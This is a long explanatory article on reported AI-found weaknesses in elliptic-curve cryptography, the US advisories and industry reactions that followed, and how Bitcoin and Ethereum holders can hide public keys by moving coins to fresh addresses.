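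Green had already bet Valsorda that mathematicians would break the new lattice-based defences before quantum computers broke current encryption. Hall describes the bet in *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*. It runs until the end of 2040, and the loser pays a charity. In October, Drake warned of a third outcome, in which mathematicians (or their software) break current encryption first.

### Why codebreaking might suit AI

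The AI Frontiers essay *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, which appeared a month before Drake's post, makes the fullest published case for taking AI cryptanalysis seriously. It covers public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a public channel, and focuses mainly on the risk to privacy.

The essay starts from five imaginary worlds, described by Russell Impagliazzo in 1995, that differ in which mathematical problems are hard. In "Cryptomania", public-key encryption is possible. In "Minicrypt", it is not, but some functions are still easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is enough for hash functions, shared-key ciphers and digital signatures. We appear to live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it. Perhaps any mathematical problem with enough structure to let strangers agree on a secret also has enough to let an eavesdropper work it out.

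Only cryptocurrencies with the right kind of signature would fit the essay's claim that people could still use cryptocurrencies in Minicrypt. Secure signatures would exist there because they can be built from hash functions, but ECDSA would very probably not be one of them. People also use elliptic curves to agree on secrets, and in Minicrypt that method would have to be insecure. Breaking it is closely related to solving the discrete logarithm problem, which ECDSA needs to be hard, so that problem would almost certainly be easy too. The move from Cryptomania to Minicrypt would therefore be about as bad for today's wallets as anything Drake described.

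The essay then gives reasons to think AI could be good at finding attacks. One is that success is easy to recognise, because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't. AI companies train their models in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. This requires a quick and reliable way to check answers, which cryptanalysis provides. A trainer can also weaken a scheme until a model can break it and then gradually raise the difficulty.

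Training a model with rewards works better for some targets than for others. A cipher with seven rounds is harder to break than one with six and may require a new idea, so each extra round can teach the model something. Elliptic curves have no rounds, though a trainer can make the keys shorter. But Pollard's method already breaks short keys, so a model could earn the reward by learning that method without discovering anything new. The trainer could instead reward only attacks that take fewer steps than Pollard's, but then the model might never earn a first reward to learn from, because people have found so few such attacks on ordinary curves in forty years.

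Another reason is that AI can add labour to a small field. The main online archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers. The essay's guess is that any one area of post-quantum cryptography has perhaps a few hundred. AI models may be less brilliant than the best of these researchers, but they will follow up every lead, however tedious. HAWK's symmetry seems to have been found this way.

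Nobody knows exactly how much human effort has gone into the elliptic-curve problem. *New website* (Green, 2026) announced a survey, still in progress, of how many hours people have spent trying to break the problems behind public-key encryption. Green compiled it with help from Claude and GPT-6 Astra. If 300 specialists had each spent 1,500 hours a year on elliptic curves for 40 years, the total would be 18 million hours. Ten thousand copies of a model, running day and night, would match that total in 75 days.

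The comparison overstates what the models can do. On some problems, an hour of a model's work is worth less than an hour of a great mathematician's, and ten thousand copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Green compares working with current models to wading in a pond whose floor drops away suddenly. He found them helpful up to a certain point and no help beyond it, though he could feel that limit moving outwards. A fast attack on elliptic curves may lie well beyond the limit if it needs an entirely new theory, but more labour could be enough if it needs an overlooked connection between existing theories.

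The essay also points out that AI could cause serious trouble without breaking every possible scheme. NIST estimates that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If models broke individual schemes faster than replacements could be adopted, users would always be relying on a broken one.

### Learning from examples of keys

All the attacks above came from language models that read papers and tested ideas, much as human researchers do. A cruder approach is to train a neural network on many matching pairs of private and public keys, in the hope that it learns to guess the private key from the public one. Anyone can generate as many pairs as they like, so the approach sounds promising.

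A neural network trained to find private keys from public keys can appear to work when the keys are short. There are only about a million 20-bit private keys, so the training data can include all of them and the network can memorise the answers, which is no better than looking them up in a table. For secp256k1, even a trillion examples would cover about one key in 10⁶⁵. The network would have to learn a general pattern, and there is no obvious one in the coordinates of successive multiples of G.

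A network that could solve even a small share of the 256-bit keys on a curve would be enough to break the curve, so it is very unlikely that a network has got part of the way unnoticed. Suppose a network could solve one key in a thousand. An attacker who met a key it couldn't solve could add a known multiple of G to the public key, which shifts the private key by a known amount, and try again. On the toy curve, adding 3G to the public key 16G gives 19G. If the network could solve 19G, the attacker would subtract 3 from 19 to get the original private key. After a few thousand attempts the attacker would almost certainly succeed, so nearly all keys on a given curve are equally hard. Results on tiny keys don't indicate that a network will soon solve even a small share of 256-bit keys.

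### What if there is nothing to find?

A more basic objection than Lindell's is that a fast algorithm for the curve problem may not exist. If none exists, an AI system could not find one, however good it was at mathematics.

This is also where the comparison with AI's record in mathematics is weakest. An AI system working on an open conjecture can usually succeed by either proving or disproving it. Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Someone who wants to steal bitcoin can use only a result that makes the curve problem easy to solve. A proof that the problem is hard would also be a major achievement for AI, but it would make every wallet safer.

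Let q be the probability that a practical attack exists that runs on ordinary computers, and p the probability that AI finds it within, say, two years if it does exist. The probability of a break in that time is q × p. Nearly everything Drake said about mathematical superintelligence is a reason to raise p, but p cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed q. Someone who thinks q is 5% should therefore put the probability of a break at no more than 5%, however impressive they find the latest proofs.

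Nobody can calculate q. The theorem about generic algorithms does not cover attacks that use the coordinates. Shor's algorithm shows that the problem has structure a quantum computer could exploit. Most specialists doubt that an ordinary computer can exploit it too, but they can't prove it. An attack could also exist without being practical. The quantum attack on lattices was a real discovery about their structure, but it required more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A similar discovery about elliptic curves would make headlines around the world, but it would not put any coins at risk.

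I would expect most cryptographers to have put q well below one half in October, though none of those quoted gave a number.

 

Failed attempts should also change the estimate. Suppose q is 10%, and a powerful system would have a 50% chance of finding a practical attack if one existed. If the system makes a serious attempt and finds nothing, q falls to about 5%. A second, equally good and independent attempt that also failed would bring it below 3%. Failed attacks by powerful AI could therefore become the best evidence that elliptic curves are safe.

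To show whether skill at mathematics carries over to breaking codes, the companies would have to publish their failures, and they mostly announce successes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has urged them to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A company that had seriously tried to break secp256k1 and failed could reassure many people by describing the attempt. A company that had succeeded would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so outsiders cannot learn much from silence alone. By 3 December, Drake was saying that AI had found an attack on standard elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers, according to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026). Nobody had confirmed his claim.

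## Has a faster attack on elliptic curves been found since the warning?

Researchers have published attacks that are faster in theory, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably have a more serious one that they have not published. As of 8 December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a method that could recover a Bitcoin or Ethereum key. Drake's claim of 3 December gained some support four days later, when the New York Times reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. Both companies acknowledge finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography but have not said whether any of them affect elliptic curves.

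In the table, "confirmed" means the people responsible published the information themselves. "Reported" means a news organisation published it without public confirmation, and "rumoured" means hearsay or one person's estimate.

| Date in 2026 | Development | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | A paper presents a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms | Confirmed, but theoretical |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use | Confirmed |
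| 3 December | Google announces that Chrome will reject some keys on the curve P-256 | Confirmed, apart from the exact reason |
| 3 December or later | Bruce Schneier passes on a claim that P-256 is broken | Rumoured |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the discoveries without naming an algorithm | Confirmed |
| 6 December | Reuters describes NSA limits on the companies' cryptographic research | Reported |
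| 7 December | The New York Times says the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography | Reported |

### Subexponential algorithms in theory

On 24 November, paper 2026/3020 appeared on ePrint, the main online archive for cryptography research. It presents a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms that is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. Pollard's search relies on random choices, so its 2¹²⁸ steps are an average, and an unlucky attacker needs more.

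The algorithm from researchers in Bochum, which builds on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, may be the same work or a separate one. kjfriedo's headline uses the plural "attacks", which is only weak evidence that there are two. AI contributed to the Bochum algorithm at least indirectly, because OpenAI's model produced the refutation.

A subexponential algorithm for ordinary elliptic curves is a historic result, but it may beat Pollard's method only at key lengths nobody will use. People discussing these results publicly treat 256-bit keys as unaffected in practice.

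OpenAI's refutation shows how this can happen. Suppose an algorithm for curves had the same running time, 2 to the power of c × n log log n/√(log n), where n is the key length in bits and c is a constant. Take c as 1 and use base-2 logarithms. For a 256-bit key, log n is 8 and log log n is 3, so the exponent would be 256 × 3/√8, or about 272, compared with 128 for Pollard's method. The new algorithm would match Pollard's method only when keys were 2²⁵⁶ bits long. With a smaller constant, it would do so at a shorter key length, so whether it would be faster in practice depends on details that this kind of formula leaves out.

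These results are unlikely to explain what the US government did the following week, because an algorithm with no practical effect on 256-bit keys would give the government little reason to rush their replacement.

### The announcements of 2 December

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of "national security systems", which include the government's classified networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a press release quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency gave as a reason that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agency wrote that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat.

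In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies said they reached this view in consultation with the companies.

The agencies also wrote that AI's success with unsolved mathematical problems has "real implications" for cryptography. Yehuda Lindell had said in October that there was no logical basis for inferring a danger to elliptic curves from that success. The agencies don't answer his argument, but they don't need to rely on that inference because the companies had told them about actual discoveries.

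British cybersecurity officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affects cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. Since two governments have acknowledged the discovery, its existence is hard to doubt, but its importance is much less certain. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

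Such warnings are unusual. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, said in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that he was "fairly surprised" to see one from the NSA. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the call for a faster transition.

The following day NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, wrote that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum schemes. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this seems to refer to Anthropic's published work on lattices, not the private disclosures. NIST also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older standards, but did not say whether RSA, elliptic curves or both had a new problem.

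### Valsorda's reading of the NSA advisory

The best public clue is a list in the technical advisory that accompanied the NSA's press release. The agency tells operators to record which algorithms their systems use and to look especially for those on the list. It includes elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 (which have 384-bit and 521-bit keys), EdDSA (a signature scheme commonly used with a 256-bit curve), and pairing-based cryptography.

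Valsorda inferred from this that 256-bit curves were the problem. P-256, one of the most widely used curves on the web, is on the list because the NSA exempts only the two larger curves in its family. Most pairing systems also use groups of roughly 2²⁵⁶ points. RSA is not on the list, and the NSA recommends RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet adopt post-quantum signatures.

He also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without major progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. Valsorda suggested that "immediate and widespread" could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations could afford to run. The threat might then spread if someone improved the method.

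Ryan Hurst, a specialist in web certificates, read the same list and was less convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see both in the new advisory with or without an attack. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, explains in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure.

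The advisory permits 2,048-bit RSA keys where older systems need them, which favours Valsorda. These keys have about 112 bits of security, whereas P-256 was supposed to have 128. If the NSA were only trying to remove the weakest algorithms, it would have had more reason to object to the RSA keys. But it might have made the exception for compatibility, because some old equipment may not support anything better.

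The list is even harder for bitcoin owners to interpret. Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is on it only because it is neither P-384 nor P-521, so the NSA could have written the same list without considering Bitcoin. But Valsorda's summary covers both P-256 and Curve25519, which have different equations and different primes. If he is right about both, the weakness isn't specific to one curve, and secp256k1 is more likely to share it.

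### Chrome drops P-256 certificate authorities

A day after the advisory, Google announced a change to its web browser that fits Valsorda's reading. When you visit a secure website, it sends your browser a certificate, which confirms the site's public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Anyone who could forge an authority's signature could impersonate almost any website, so the authorities' signing keys are among the most valuable on the internet.

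According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA with the P-256 curve from 15 March 2027. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same signature algorithm with a different curve of the same size, secp256k1. Certicom Research's standard lists both curves, with P-256 under the name secp256r1.

Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about one in four unexpired web certificates depend on such a key. Nearly all of these will expire before the deadline, so most websites will get a replacement at their next renewal. The authorities will have to issue the replacements using P-384 or RSA keys. Chrome will not check websites' own keys for now, but Google strongly encourages operators to move those away from P-256 too.

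The permitted replacements, P-384 and RSA, suggest that Google is worried about an attack that runs on ordinary computers and works on 256-bit curves but not on larger ones or on RSA. Switching to them would do little to protect against quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm works on both.

The Chrome change is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Google may be following the NSA's advice without knowing anything more about the discovery. Google recommends authorities that meet the agency's older standard and links to its new advisory, and the only reasons it gives are "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks." If Google is only following that advice, the Chrome change and Valsorda's conclusion are both based on the same advisory.

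### What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at both companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics", which rules out an ordinary programming mistake that a software update could fix without changing the algorithm. They also wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", but this is true of any mathematical weakness and doesn't show whether anyone else had found them earlier. The weaknesses are not present in the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

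Like the government, the companies wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. That reading is reasonable, but the companies' own plans suggest they think the problem is more than academic. They had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move the most critical ones sooner.

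A small theoretical improvement would hardly justify that. Nobody replaced secp256k1 over the 0.8 bits of security lost to its shortcut map. The companies must think the weaknesses are much larger or soon will be. Their statement gives no figure and does not mention elliptic curves, Bitcoin or Ethereum.

### The New York Times report

TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* ("Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly found flaws in elliptic-curve cryptography") summarises a New York Times article of 7 December that relied on people familiar with the matter. They said Anthropic first found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November. The discovery prompted the government and the technology companies to urge organisations to strengthen their security. Both companies responded only by referring to their joint statement.

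This is the strongest report so far that the secret discovery concerns elliptic curves. It agrees with Valsorda's reading of the advisory, and its sources are said to know about the discovery. But the sources are unnamed, and the companies have neither confirmed nor denied the report.

The summaries do not mention secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, as one of the affected curves. The weakness might affect all elliptic curves, only the smaller ones, or only those with some special property. The summaries also do not say how many bits of security the attack removes, how much computing it needs, or whether anyone has used it to recover a full-size key. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) cautions that the finding "does not establish a breach of Bitcoin, bank transactions or communications systems".

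It is also unclear what "largely" means here. OpenAI may have found a weaker version of the attack, or the same attack by a different route. It may also have known that there was something to find, which can make a search much easier. The companies' phrase "separately found" suggests that OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic's method. If two companies could find much the same weakness within about two months, others with similar models might soon find it too.

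The timing of Anthropic's discovery is not evidence that Drake knew about it when he published his warning on 7 October. The summaries give only the month of the discovery, so it could have come before or after his post. They do not mention him, and the reasons he gave in public were OpenAI's mathematical results and the structure of elliptic curves.

### Rumours about how bad it is

Several people, some with more inside knowledge than others, have said more than the companies. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on X that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". He told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

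Prince's first post is the best evidence that RSA might be affected too, but Prince may just have been cautious. The advisory, which recommends RSA as a stopgap, and the Financial Times report that Wang cites both suggest that RSA is not affected.

Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier added a note to a blog post of 3 December saying he had heard from a reliable source that the elliptic curve P-256 was broken. Schneier also pointed out that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken once any attack beats its claimed security level, even if the attack is impractical to run. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the issue a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

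Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer and co-founder of the blockchain company StarkWare, estimates that the number of steps an attack needs has fallen to the cube root of the number of possible keys, though this is unconfirmed. The cube root of 2²⁵⁶ is about 2⁸⁵, so a 256-bit curve would have about 85 bits of security instead of 128.

That would be an extraordinary result, reducing the work of an attack by a factor of about seven trillion, but it would still fall well short of Drake's definition of a break. A GPU cluster that could finish a 60-bit attack in a week would need about 800,000 years for this one, if each step took the same amount of work. On the scale EconoTimes attributes to Drake, a nation-state might manage an 80-bit attack, and this 85-bit attack would take about 40 times as much work. Nobody has confirmed that the estimate describes what Anthropic found.

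CoinDesk, as quoted by Tsai, reported that four bitcoin wallets dating from the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoin on 3 December, hours after the US warning. The wallets had been inactive for nearly 17 years, and the coins went to newer, more secure types of address. The transfers are poor evidence of an attack. Very old coins would attract a thief because many of them have exposed public keys, but an owner worried by the warning would also have had good reason to move them that day.

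### Did the NSA already know?

Wang speculates that AI has rediscovered a weakness the NSA knew about by 2015. He says Alfred Menezes, one of the mathematicians who used pairings to break supersingular curves, suspects the same.

Wang's main evidence is a change in the NSA's list of approved algorithms. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 and required P-384, which has 192 bits of security, while accepting 128 bits from RSA and ordinary discrete logarithms. Wang asks why only curves needed the extra margin. That year the agency also told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead.

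The NSA explained at the time that progress in quantum computing had made elliptic curves a poor long-term investment. Wang finds this unconvincing because no quantum computer in 2015 was close to breaking either curves or RSA. But the agency has to plan much further ahead than most organisations because, as Hurst points out, military and intelligence systems may keep the same equipment for decades. Telling a supplier not to pay for two upgrades in a row could simply have been sensible.

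Wang also asks how the NSA could be confident in P-384 only weeks after learning of a surprising new attack, since attacks tend to improve. The agency's confidence would make sense if it had studied the weakness for a decade. But the advisory offers P-384 only as a temporary measure, which requires much less confidence. The agency might also have had nothing better to recommend for systems that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures.

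A third argument concerns hybrid encryption, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum scheme so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA long resisted hybrids, and Wang thinks it may have known that the curve added little protection. But the agency accepts hybrids in the new advisory. Valsorda thinks this supports a more innocent explanation, that the NSA had only wanted to avoid the extra complexity.

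The suspicion persists partly because the NSA did put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as John D. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Anthropic's October discovery about the seeds makes it less likely that the agency planted a weakness in the standard curves, but doesn't rule out that it later found a natural one. Soghoian says a key question is who found the weakness first, and that only people with access to classified information can answer it.

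### The dispute over vague disclosure

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has complained that the disclosures are too vague. People responsible for a blockchain need to know whether its curve is affected and roughly how much time they have. The official statements include neither, so developers have to decide whether to rush or delay an upgrade without knowing how urgent it is.

Soghoian makes a similar complaint about the internet as a whole. He fears an upgrade as large as the one before 2000, when organisations fixed software that could not handle the new date, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more and can take important systems offline. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Everyone else is working from "breadcrumbs" that may be wrong. He wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them speak, and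 have NIST represent it in public instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

The companies defend their secrecy by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Publishing a practical attack before people had replaced the affected keys would help thieves more than anyone else.

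Even a partial description could help an attacker. Someone who knows that a method exists, which curves it works on and how much time it saves can direct a search much better than someone who doubts there is anything to find. Withholding the dates also makes sense, since they could reveal which generation of model was able to make the discovery.

The companies could still say more without explaining how the attack works. They could state whether secp256k1 is affected and whether its remaining security is closer to 120 bits or 80. Developers could then judge which systems to upgrade first. The disclosure would give rivals some encouragement, but they already know from the government's warning that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

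Secrecy is less useful if others are likely to find the same attack soon. Wang expects a Chinese model to find it within a few months to a year. The companies acknowledged in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

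According to Soghoian, Reuters reported the next day that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI work on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances for researchers and an agency "first look" at their findings. Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and will not work. If the restrictions last, they would make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the companies have tried and failed to break secp256k1 with their models.

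## What is bunker mode, and whom would it protect?

Bunker mode means keeping coins at an address that has never been used to sign anything, and abandoning it after its first signature. In his October post, part of which Torpey reproduces, Drake recommended "a controlled mass migration of assets to fresh addresses", whose public keys "remain hidden behind a hash". Bunker mode hides the public key, without which a thief has no discrete logarithm to solve, but it does not repair ECDSA. It needs no change to the network's rules, so a holder can start at any time.

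Bitcoin users found the advice familiar. Wise points out that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, recommended using a new key pair for every transaction in October 2008, to protect privacy. Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter for Bitcoin Magazine, joked that only an Ethereum developer would call this bunker mode. But a large share of all bitcoin sits at addresses whose owners never followed the advice.

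### Following ten bitcoin into the bunker

Suppose a holder has 10 bitcoin at address A, from which she has made payments before. The table ignores fees.

| Step | What the holder does | Whose public key can others read? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps 10 bitcoin at A | A's, since her first payment from it |
| 2 | Creates address B with a new private key | A's |
| 3 | Sends all 10 bitcoin from A to B | A's |
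| 4 | Leaves the coins at B | A's, but A is now empty |
| 5 | Pays a shop 1 bitcoin from B and sends the other 9 to a new address, C | B's, from the moment she sends the payment |
| 6 | Waits for a block to include the payment | B's, while it still guards 10 bitcoin |
| 7 | Leaves 9 bitcoin at C and never uses B again | A's and B's, but both are empty |

During step 4 a thief can see only a 160-bit hash of B's key. Trying private keys until one produced the right address would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, even with a better attack on elliptic curves. That is about four billion times as many steps as Pollard's method needs against a visible key.

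Step 5 is easy in Bitcoin because a transaction always spends a received amount in full, and the wallet can send the change to any address the owner chooses. But if B had received two separate deposits, spending one would reveal the key that protects the other, so the owner would have to move both.

She can also accidentally undo the protection by choosing a Taproot address for B, because that would reveal its key from the start. The key can also leak without a Bitcoin payment, for example if she signs a message with it or uses it on another blockchain.

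Someone whose coins sit at a hashed address that has never signed anything is already in bunker mode. Moving those coins to another fresh address would add no protection, and it would expose the old public key while the transaction waited to be confirmed.

### How fast would the attack have to be?

The weak point is step 6, which lasts about ten minutes on average and longer if the holder offers too low a fee. To cut Drake's week-long attack to ten minutes, a thief would need about 1,000 large GPU clusters instead of one, or a method that removed roughly ten more bits of security. Bunker mode therefore works well against the attack he described, even for people who occasionally spend.

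Bunker mode works much less well against a quantum computer that could find a key in minutes. Coins would still be safe until they were spent, but an attacker could try to find the key and steal them whenever a payment was waiting to be confirmed. A holder could avoid the public queue by sending the payment directly to a miner, but would have to trust that miner.

### Whom did Drake want to move first?

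Drake wanted the largest holders to move first, but told them not to rush. His October post named companies that hold assets for many customers or issue tokens, including Binance, Robinhood and Tether.

EconoTimes reports that by December Drake thought a move could help custodians (companies that hold coins for others) and anyone with more than about $10 million or 50 bitcoin. These two thresholds don't match. At the closing price on 6 December, 50 bitcoin was worth about $2.3 million, and $10 million would have bought about 215 bitcoin.

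A threshold of this size makes sense against a slow attack. Renting 10,000 GPUs for a week at, say, $2 an hour each would cost about $3.4 million, so a thief who paid that much per key would ignore most people's savings. The threshold would fall if the attack got cheaper.

Drake was more urgent in remarks reported by the news site Unchained on 3 December, according to a summary by Basis Desk, whose articles are AI-generated. He wanted Binance to empty two exposed addresses "ASAP" and gave custodians eight to twelve weeks, which would end between 28 January and 25 February 2027. He said individuals with less than $10 million did not need to act. He called his projections "speculative best guesses", and the cryptographer Jonas Nick called the evidence that 256-bit curves were broken "very thin".

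### How many bitcoin have exposed keys?

Stone reports that Rafael Schultze-Kraft, co-founder of the blockchain data firm Glassnode, counted about 6.26 million bitcoin, roughly 31% of the supply, at addresses with visible public keys. In early 2021 the share was 24.8%, or about 4.6 million coins, so exposure grew while warnings about quantum computers were common.

About 4.33 million of these coins are at reused addresses, where the owner received money after already spending from the same address. Many of these owners can fix this with a single transaction if they still have their private keys. The other 1.94 million or so coins are at types of address that reveal the public key immediately. They include about 1.71 million very old coins, many of which may have no living owner or surviving private key.

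Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency investment firm, has a somewhat higher count. That count fell 3.7% in the week to early December, to just under 7 million, according to The Rupture Brief's *Binance Moves About $15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2026). The two firms may classify some addresses differently.

### Binance tries it

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, announced on 5 December that it would move bitcoin from its cold wallets, whose private keys it keeps offline, to unused addresses. In *Binance Moves $15.8 Billion in Bitcoin. How Real Is the Quantum Threat?*, Rivas (2026) checked eight of the ten addresses Binance published. On 7 December, those eight held about 340,526 bitcoin, or 1.7% of the supply.

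One old wallet had held nearly 248,600 bitcoin behind a single exposed key, but by 7 December it held about 0.04. Rivas traced one transfer of almost exactly 38,000 bitcoin, worth about $1.8 billion, from that wallet to a new address. The fee was 0.0000235 bitcoin, or roughly a dollar, so a large holder can easily afford to move coins.

Binance's move came two days after Drake's call, but also just after the NSA's warning and a crash in the bitcoin price. The company described the move as standard address management and discussed quantum computers in its notice. It is therefore hard to say how much Drake influenced the decision.

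The weekly fall Galaxy reported, 3.7% to just under 7 million bitcoin, is at most about 270,000 bitcoin, fewer than Binance alone moved. This suggests that other owners exposed more coins that week than they protected, though Galaxy's count may instead have left out some of Binance's transfers.

The new addresses hold between about 23,000 and 66,000 bitcoin each. The next time Binance pays from the largest, it will have to move the remaining coins, worth up to $3 billion, to another new address to keep them protected. EconoTimes' *Binance Moves Cold-Wallet Holdings in Post-Quantum Security Upgrade* reports that Binance also plans to update its proof of reserves, the evidence that it holds what it owes customers. Some exchanges prove ownership by signing a message with the address's private key. Here, that would reveal the public key and end the protection, but the transfers already link the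 new addresses to Binance's known wallets.

### Why is this harder on Ethereum?

An ordinary Ethereum address also hides its public key behind a hash until the first signature. But Ethereum leaves the rest of the balance at the same address after a payment, and anyone can now compute that address's public key. The owner has to move the remainder separately, and Wise reports that Drake wanted this done in the same block if possible.

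*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that until 2025 an ordinary account could make only one payment per signature. A later upgrade lets a user combine several payments under one signature, which makes it easier to make a payment and move the remaining balance at the same time. But an account often holds many kinds of token, each of which needs its own transfer. It may also have loans or deposits in applications that identify the user by address, and some of these are difficult or impossible to move.

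Businesses that make many payments have a further problem. Donnelly says one of Binance's Ethereum wallets has sent 18.9 million transactions. It is a hot wallet, meaning it is connected to the internet, and it pays customers automatically around the clock. Giving it a new address after every payment would require 18.9 million addresses and a second transfer each time. An exchange can put its reserves in bunker mode, but it needs to keep some money outside to pay withdrawals.

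### Who cannot use the bunker?

Ethereum's validators cannot hide their public keys, which go on record when they join. Their job also requires them to sign a vote about every six and a half minutes. Someone who stole a validator's signing key could get it fined, though a properly configured validator sends withdrawals to a separate address, which can be a fresh one. Basis Desk reports that Drake considers the curve validators use, BLS12-381, even more exposed than secp256k1.

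Smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that can hold money, have no private key, but many have administrators who sign with ordinary keys and can change the program or move its funds. A user who deposits money in such a contract from a fresh address still relies on an administrator whose public key may have been visible for years. Some contracts also accept proofs built on the pairing curve BN254, and a thief who broke that curve might forge a proof without any user's key.

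Nobody can move coins whose private keys are lost. Researchers estimate that Satoshi mined about 1.1 million bitcoin, almost none of which has ever moved, and nobody knows whether the keys still exist. Some owners of old coins do still have their keys. International Business Times' *AI Progress Ignited Crypto Security Fears* (2026) reports that an early miner recently moved 15,400 bitcoin, worth about $714 million, for the first time in nearly 17 years.

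Drake thanked Satoshi's wallets for the protection they would give smaller investors, since thieves would presumably attack them first. But thieves might start elsewhere, because Satoshi's coins are mostly in lots of 50, each with its own key, while Binance's old wallet had about 5,000 times as much behind a single key. If breaking a key cost $3.4 million, a thief would lose money on each of Satoshi's lots.

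However, a thief might not need to profit from the coins themselves. Stone quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya describing someone who drains Satoshi's wallet, bets that the price will fall, and then tells everyone. Bunker mode would not protect against the fall in price. Bitcoin lost about 17% between Basis Desk's report on 3 December and the close on 6 December, without anyone demonstrating an attack.

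### What could go wrong in a migration?

Vitalik Buterin answered Drake on the day of the post. He wanted people to take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and reduce their exposure to it, but he did not recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds to new wallets today". Stone adds that botched migrations had cost Buterin more than hacks had.

Buterin's advice is close to Drake's, since both men opposed haste. They differ mainly in emphasis, because Drake was asking an entire industry to start planning a move, while Buterin was talking to individuals who might move their coins right away. A person in a hurry can lose coins, usually permanently, by mistyping an address, failing to back up the new key, or following a link from a criminal offering to help.

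Large companies make expensive mistakes too. On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in about twenty minutes. Donnelly blames North Korea. Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, without anyone stealing its keys or breaking any cryptography. Bunker mode would not have stopped this. A migration gives attackers a good opportunity to slip in a transaction of their own, because the company has to sign unusually large transactions to unfamiliar addresses.

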